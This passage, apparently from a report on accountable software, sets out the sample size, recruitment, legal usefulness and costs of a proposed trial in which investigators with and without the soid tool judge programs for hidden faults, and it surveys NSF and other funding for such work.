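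Four verdicts from one person aren't independent, because a skilled investigator tends to get more of them right. If the correlation between them is 0.2, they contain about as much information as 2.5 independent verdicts. Each group therefore needs at least 38 people, and recruiting 40 allows for two dropouts. If the tool helps much more with some programs than with others, the researchers would also need more than ten programs to generalise.

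The trial would succeed if the investigators with the tool gave significantly more correct verdicts without raising more false alarms. The trial would measure false alarms less precisely than correct verdicts. If both groups wrongly flagged about 20% of the sound programs, the estimated difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

Recruitment would be hard. For *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kleanthous and Kasinidou recruited 150 people with legal backgrounds through the online platform Prolific, but their study concerned future legal practitioners, and experienced investigators are much scarcer. With only 20 investigators, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if it were nearly 40 percentage points or more. A practical compromise is to run the full trial with law and computing graduates, then a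 smaller one with professionals to see whether they use the tool in the same way.

A correct verdict may not help the person affected. Stewart points out that someone can have evidence but no place to present it, or win an appeal and get no correction. The researchers could then give the investigators' reports to judges and ask what each finding establishes. The reports would fail this test if judges took "the car would have moved whatever the signal" as proof that the car was trying to crash.

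### Who funds the work

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) created a programme, Designing Accountable Software Systems, that requires software researchers to work with researchers in law or the social sciences. The first call closed in April 2021, and a later one had deadlines in January 2022 and January 2023. Both calls are now archived, but NSF invites further proposals that combine social, legal and technical research in its *Dear Colleague Letter* on the programme's future.

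An NSF award announced in July 2022 gave William & Mary, a university in Virginia, $750,000 to research compliance with open-source software licences. NSF has also funded a project that aims to produce technical guidance for evaluating and buying software that detects benefits fraud. A related programme on responsible technology offered teams in its second phase up to $1.5 million over three years, according to NSF.

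NSF also supported soid, as did a US Department of Defense fellowship, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Austrian state of Styria. Rossi's work on regulators received money from the Italian research ministry and the EU's recovery fund.

The trial described above would fit within a grant the size of William & Mary's. Eighty investigators working 16 hours each at an assumed $150 an hour would cost $192,000, plus the cost of preparing the programs and marking the verdicts. A test set is harder to fund because someone must keep adding new secret faults as developers learn the old ones, and that work continues after a three-year grant ends.
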